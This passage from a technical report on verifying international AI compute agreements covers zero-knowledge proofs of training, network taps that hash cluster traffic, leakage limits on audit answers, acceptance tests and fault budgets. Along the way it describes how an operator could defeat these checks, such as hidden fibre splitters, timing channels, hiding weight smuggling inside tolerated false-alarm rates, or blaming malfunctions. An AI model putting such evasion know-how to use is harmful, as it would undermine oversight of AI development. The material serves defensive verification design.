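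The proposal starts with a commitment to the whole plan. Before training, the operator publishes

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, R(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$$

where each $R$ is the root of a Merkle tree and $W_0$ is the starting weights. The specification describes the model and the training procedure and stays secret. During training, the operator's chips publish Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values for every layer at every step. A tap that belongs to the auditor separately hashes the traffic between servers. Without it, the operator could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

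Later, the auditor picks a training step and some random positions in its results. The operator reloads the weights for that step and reruns the step on ordinary AI chips. The operator then feeds the values at those positions into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that the program ran correctly. The program checks that the values belong to the published Merkle trees, repeats the arithmetic behind the chosen positions, and compares any values sent over the network with the tap's hashes. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

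Checking only some positions saves most of the work. A matrix of 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, and the proposal would check 4,605. If at least 1 per cent of the entries were false, the chance of missing them all would be

$$0.99^{4{,}605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

If only one entry in a million were false, the check would miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

The virtual machine would reproduce the rounding of AI chips step by step, so the operator would not have to convert its model to whole numbers. The operator would still have to make training exactly repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests on eight H100 chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect repeatable training and the extra hashing together to add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

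They estimate that a working demonstration is about 36 months away and list 13 unsolved problems, including matching network traffic to the values it carries. The riskiest is proving that the backward pass of training was computed correctly. They write that nobody has done this for even a million parameters, and that failure would force a redesign. They presumably mean in floating-point arithmetic, since they also cite whole-number proofs of training for larger models. The design does not yet cover models that send each token through only some of their parts, training by reinforcement learning, or traffic inside a server. All three are now common in frontier AI, so even a successful demonstration would leave much of current training unchecked.

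### Comparing the three methods

The estimated cost of a check in an evaluation environment is three times the earlier estimate for replay on server processors, because three clusters do the same work.

| | Evaluation environment | Confidential computing | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom each side must trust | Its own cluster, and the guards and splitters around all three | The chip's maker and its signing keys | The mathematics and the program that checks proofs |
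| Cost of one check | About 4 processor-minutes for a 6,000-token request, or at least 40 if the processors imitate AI chips | Roughly one ordinary replay; 20 to 85 minutes for an inspector's full audit of a codebase | About 1 to 1.5 minutes on one AI chip in the newest published tests |
| What an answer can leak | The agreed result, plus any deliberate faults | Up to 2 bits from a four-way answer, plus anything that escapes the chip | Pass or fail, and usually the model's architecture |
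| Readiness | Design | Hardware on sale; Rowstron's audit system tested with emulated hardware | Working provers for whole-number models, but not yet joined to a traffic log |

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust and would be the best choice if they covered the models and arithmetic that operators use. Cankaya treats them as a possible later replacement for the evaluation environment, if they mature. A sensible intermediate step would be to use proofs for narrow claims, such as that an answer came from a small approved model, and the evaluation environment for everything else.

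Proofs may eventually help with questions of judgement too. An operator could prove that an agreed screening model was run on the hidden text and flagged nothing as forbidden, though the model could still have missed something. Repeated audits can also take less work. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proofs about training, the operator commits to released weights once and reuses that commitment in later audits.

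### What a year of answers can disclose

Whichever method does the checking, the answers themselves carry information. If an auditor receives $N$ answers, each with $a$ possible values, they can disclose at most

$$N \log_2 a \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the auditor makes 3,200 challenges a month and gets a separate yes or no for each. A year's answers would reveal at most 38,400 bits, or 4.8 kilobytes. Extracting a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 200 million years, but a single year's answers could disclose 150 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

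This is the worst case, in which the auditor can design tests that are equally likely to pass or fail depending on a secret. Honest random checks disclose much less. If one answer in a thousand is a no, each answer carries on average

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

and the year's total is about 440 bits.

When an answer arrives can reveal more than the answer itself. If a dishonest machine could choose to reply in any of 60 distinguishable seconds, each reply could leak another 5.9 bits. The table gives the upper limits.

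| What the auditor receives | Answers a year | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no for each monthly audit | 12 | 12 bits |
| Forty four-way answers a week | 2,080 | 4,160 bits |
| A yes or no for each of 3,200 challenges a month | 38,400 | 38,400 bits |
| The same, with each reply free to arrive in any of 60 seconds | 38,400 | About 265,000 bits |

One combined answer a month, released at a fixed time, would disclose very little. The auditor would learn that an entry had failed but not which one, so the agreement would need a separate procedure for revealing more after a failure. Drawing the challenges jointly also helps. The operator should still keep long-lived keys out of the evaluation environment, because even a small leak can compromise one.

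## Testing the installed log and handling failed checks

A failed entry may be evidence of a breach, but it may also come from a loose connector or a badly configured tap. To tell the two apart, both sides need to know how the equipment behaves when nobody is cheating, and they should learn this before the log counts as evidence.

Cankaya leaves secure installation out of his system overview, though he says a complete design would have to cover it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that a status review by Amodo Design rated both the assurance of tap installation and physical security with audits as not on track. An acceptance procedure can still start from the requirements in Cankaya's note on taps: all traffic passes through the taps, the taps record it without omission, duplication or forgery, and the auditor receives every hash in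 order.

### Six acceptance tests

Inspectors would begin by following every cable from end to end, including those in the administrators' separate network, and comparing it with the network plan. An undeclared splitter ahead of a tap could carry traffic past the tap, and a light meter might not reveal it. Diverting 5 per cent of the light weakens the signal by about 0.22 decibels, less than the 0.35 decibels that Cankaya's note gives as typical for an ordinary connector. A reflectometer, which sends a pulse down the fibre and times the echoes, can show where the light is lost. Inspectors can keep the trace and compare it with a new one at the next visit.

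Next, the two sides send known test traffic through each link and look for its hashes in the log. They should choose the contents jointly at random, so that neither side can prepare for them, and send some of the traffic from every server to check that it leaves by the expected route. A 100-gigabit link full of 200-byte frames carries three billion of them in 48 seconds. If the tap records them all, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the tap misses fewer than one frame in a billion under those conditions.

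A tap could pass an acceptance test and still fail in service if the test traffic is too light. When Amodo Design generated traffic on the same server that hashed it, the generator reached only about 35 gigabits a second with the smallest frames, on a link rated at 400. Amodo also had to vary the addresses on its frames, because frames with identical addresses would all have gone to a single processor core. An acceptance test should include sudden bursts and damaged frames as well as a steady stream.

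The third test compares traffic counters with the log. A full link of this kind carries 5.4 trillion frames a day, so at 100 frames per hash, the log should grow by 54 billion entries a day. A lower figure suggests the tap is dropping frames or some traffic is leaving by another route. The network switch counters belong to the operator, so the tap should also count frames as they arrive, before hashing. Amodo's bench test relied on a similar comparison.

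Inspectors then unplug the fibre into a tap, the fibre that carries its hashes, and its power supply, one at a time, and measure how long the auditor takes to notice. If the tap sends a log head every second and the agreement allows a minute's delay, an alarm should go off after about 61 seconds of silence. An active tap should also stop the traffic when it loses power.

For the fifth test, the auditor takes one log head before a batch of test traffic and another afterwards. The entry count must rise by the expected number, and a consistency proof must connect the two heads. The auditor should also test its own software on a proof with one altered hash, since software that accepts every proof would pass any test that uses only valid ones.

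Finally, the operator opens a trial sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen groups all match, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of groups would fail. A neutral party could plant 60 false declarations among them. If the evaluation environment detects all 60, it probably detects at least 95 per cent of that kind of falsehood, though it may do worse against kinds that were not planted.

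The trial should run for several weeks, because Cankaya wants testing to identify the typical false alarms and their causes. An operator planning to cheat would benefit from a high fault rate during the trial. If dirty connectors doubled the number of faults, for example, the operator could clean them afterwards and then cause deliberate failures without exceeding the rate seen in the trial. The auditor should therefore investigate the causes of faults during the trial, and both sides should repeat the relevant tests after any repair.

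### Six failures and their causes

Each failure in the table has both an innocent and a guilty explanation.

| What the auditor sees | Innocent cause | Guilty cause | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in the sequence numbers | The forwarding equipment lost a hash | The operator withheld it | The operator supplies the hash, which must fit the signed log head, and opens that group |
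| No original data | A drive failed | The operator destroyed evidence | Check whether unrelated data on the same drive are missing too |
| Data that do not match their hash | The tap missed a frame, or a stored bit flipped | The operator substituted other data | Search for one missing frame or flipped bit that restores the match |
| A replay that differs | The manifest gives a wrong setting, which changes the rounding | Another model wrote the answer, or someone altered it | Correct the setting and replay other answers from the same server |
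| Evaluation computers that disagree | One machine has a fault | One side is blocking a verdict or leaking data | Repeat the check on spare machines with the same inputs |
| A late or absent log head | A power cut or a broken fibre | Someone disabled the tap or is tampering with it | Inspect the tap, then compare its next head with the last one and with the traffic counters |

Some of these tests are nearly conclusive. For example, if the manifest lists the wrong software version, every answer from that server should fail its check, and correcting the version should make them all pass. If a correction makes only the challenged answer pass, the operator has probably searched for a setting that happens to work.

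The timing of the operator's report is another useful clue. The operator recomputes every hash as it arrives, so it learns of a mismatch within moments. The agreement can require it to report the mismatch the same day, before anyone has drawn the challenges. An operator that first mentions a fault months later, after the auditor has picked that group, has a much weaker excuse. A cheating operator would also gain little by reporting every forged group in advance, because the auditor could then concentrate its challenges on those groups.

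A tap that was offline for an hour is harder to deal with. Its next log head can show that the old entries are intact, but not what traffic crossed the cable during that hour. The hour stays unverified, even if the cause was innocent, unless the link was also down or another tap recorded the traffic.

### Seventeen thousand mismatches a day

Even a very reliable tap will produce a lot of mismatches on a large cluster. The example cluster of Cankaya and colleagues sends 200 million frames a second at most. Suppose its taps miss one frame in a billion, an assumed figure that only measurements could confirm. The number of missed frames in a day is

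$$2\times10^8 \times 10^{-9} \times 86{,}400 \approx 17{,}000$$

Nearly all of them fall in different groups, so with 100 frames per group, about 17,000 groups a day do not match the operator's copy.

Tap misses would affect about 17,000 of the cluster's 170 billion groups a day, or one in ten million. If each audit made 3,200 random challenges, only about one audit in 3,000 would include an affected group, but the operator's live comparison would find them all. If everyone grew used to ignoring 17,000 alarms a day, the alarms could hide real smuggling. If the taps in fact missed nothing and the operator had tricked the auditor into accepting this rate, the operator could dismiss 17,000 groups of full-sized frames a day as faults and smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 13 months.

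Error counters are the cheapest remedy. The tap can use each frame's checksum to count frames that arrive damaged, and it can also count frames it drops when its memory is full. If faults are independent, a daily total of about 17,000 should usually vary by only about 130 either way, so an extra 500 would stand out. The operator should limit how much count data the tap can report, because the operator cannot check every count and a malicious tap could use them to send a message. A tap that could report any of 1,000 values every second could leak about 100 kilobytes a day, whereas one daily total could leak a few bytes at most.

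The operator can also explain most mismatches by calculation. If the tap missed one frame, the operator can leave each frame out of its own copy in turn and will reproduce the logged hash within about 100 attempts. If a bit was flipped in a group of 100 short messages, there are 160,000 bits to try, and one of the fast hashing circuits proposed for the taps could finish in under a second. A cheating operator can't use this search to disguise a forbidden message, because changing one frame or bit of an innocent message will not give it the forbidden message's hash. The search leaves only the missed frame unverified, rather than the whole group. Even if the operator could choose which frames the tap missed, and filled them all with stolen data, sending out the terabyte would take about a century.

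If the faults of two taps on the same link were independent, the second would catch nearly everything the first missed, and both would miss the same frame about once in 160 years. Cankaya estimated that the edge taps of a 200,000-chip data centre would cost $885,000, so doubling them is affordable, though a second passive splitter would take more light from each link. But the faults may not be independent. Amodo's server dropped frames when its queues overflowed, and two identical taps would probably overflow in the same burst, so taps of different designs are a better choice.

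The parties must also decide what to do when two taps disagree. If matching either tap's hash is enough, false alarms are rare, but a cheat needs to compromise only one tap. Requiring both to match is safer but roughly doubles the number of alarms. A reasonable rule is to let the operator pass with one match if it can also use the search for a missing frame to explain the other tap's mismatch.

Shrinking the groups is a poor way to deal with false alarms. With ten frames to a group, about 17,000 groups a day would still fail, because each missed frame still makes one group fail. Each failure would cover a tenth as much traffic, but a year's hashes would need about €360,000 of drives instead of €36,000, and the auditor could guess the contents more easily. On these figures, counters and the search for missing frames are worth having everywhere, and second taps at the edge.

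None of this works for screening software that judges whether an answer broke the rules. Suppose the software examines a million answers a day, one of which is forbidden, and wrongly flags one innocent answer in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and no calculation can tell them apart. Readers of Cankaya's draft objected that a cheat need not avoid the samples, because it could stay within the usual range of false alarms until the auditor learned to ignore them. One reader added that this error rate limits what any later investigation can establish, whoever runs it. This is the strongest objection to relying on such software, and it favours rules that a machine can check exactly, such as a list of approved models.

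### Pleading malfunction and provoking one

The plea of malfunction changes the earlier condition for deterrence. If $a$ is the share of detected cheating that the auditor can prove was deliberate, the condition becomes

$$p \times a \times C > G$$

If the state in the earlier example can blame a malfunction in nine cases out of ten, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 2 to 20 per cent.

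An auditor looking for a pretext could also make a check fail. It could set its tap to send a hash that matches no traffic, or set its computer in the evaluation environment to disagree with the others. Such a disagreement can also leak a bit of information, which is another reason to limit how often it happens. To test whether a fault was deliberate, the parties can replace the suspect device with a sealed spare from the same batch and repeat the work. If the fault disappears, a laboratory can examine the removed device with both sides present. The examination may find a defect without showing intent, since a saboteur would try to make the damage look like ordinary wear.

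Patterns over time are often more informative than one broken part. To counter faked breakdowns, Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the log for suspicious rates of hardware failure. They estimate 96 failures a day for 200,000 chips, based on Meta's records of training Llama 3, where 16,384 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days. Ten extra failures a day would not stand out in a single day's count. Over a month they would add 300 to an expected 2,900, a total that typically varies by chance by only about 54. The comparison needs a failure rate measured on the cluster itself, because Cankaya and colleagues found no figures for chips that only serve customers.

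### Fault budgets

Cankaya proposes that the operator and the auditor agree in advance on a tolerable rate of faults and treat anything above it as suspicious. He doesn't suggest a rate, but the trial period could provide one. Suppose the trial shows that random storage faults prevent the operator from opening one group in 10,000. A monthly audit of 3,200 challenges would then produce an innocent failure about once every three months. The table shows the effect of different thresholds, assuming that a cheating operator falsifies 0.1 per cent of groups.

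| Failures in one audit that trigger an investigation | How often an honest operator faces one | Chance that one audit exposes the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 4 months | 97% |
| 2 | Every 2 years | 87% |
| 3 | Every 19 years | 68% |

Even with a threshold of three, three monthly audits would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the cheat. The parties would in effect accept a delay of two months in return for far fewer false accusations.

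A cheating operator might try to use its full allowance of two failures every month, for a total of 24 a year. An annual limit prevents this, because an honest operator would have about four failures a year on average and almost never more than ten. The auditor's devices need a separate limit, or the auditor could provoke faults without consequence. The evaluation environment can count the failures and report only whether the total is within the limit.

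### Disclosing more, one step at a time

When the total exceeds the budget, the auditor needs to learn more but should not immediately get to read customers' messages. Cankaya calls for an agreed procedure that discloses more information in stages and ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. He leaves the details open, partly because they are political.

In a workable sequence, the auditor might first name the failed hashes and give the operator three days to explain them inside the evaluation environment. If the operator cannot, the auditor challenges neighbouring groups from the same tap, hour and storage drive. Thirty challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects a tenth of the groups. Inspectors then exchange and examine the hardware. As a last resort, specialists from a mutually accepted state read the disputed data on the premises and report only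 a verdict. Each step needs a deadline because, as Cankaya notes, consequences deter only if they follow in time.

Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Patient inspection can resolve such evidence, as a case in Iran shows. In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian centrifuge sites. Iran denied having made the material and said it had arrived on imported components. The agency could not settle the matter from the particles alone, so it sought samples from the supplier's equipment, and Pakistan provided components in 2005. That September the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles, though it could not yet explain all the contamination.

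The agency had meanwhile established that Iran had failed for years to report other nuclear work, so an innocent explanation for the particles did not clear Iran in general. A cluster agreement should likewise settle each anomaly separately. The two-year wait also shows the value of collecting reference material early. Investigators would then be able to compare a suspect device with sealed spare taps, fibre traces and fault records from the acceptance tests, without asking a reluctant supplier for them after the accusation.

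Some failed checks will remain unexplained. The agreement could count each one against the annual budget and increase the number of challenges for the next few months. This would take some of an honest operator's time and computing power, but it would make a cheating operator more likely to be caught if it tried again.
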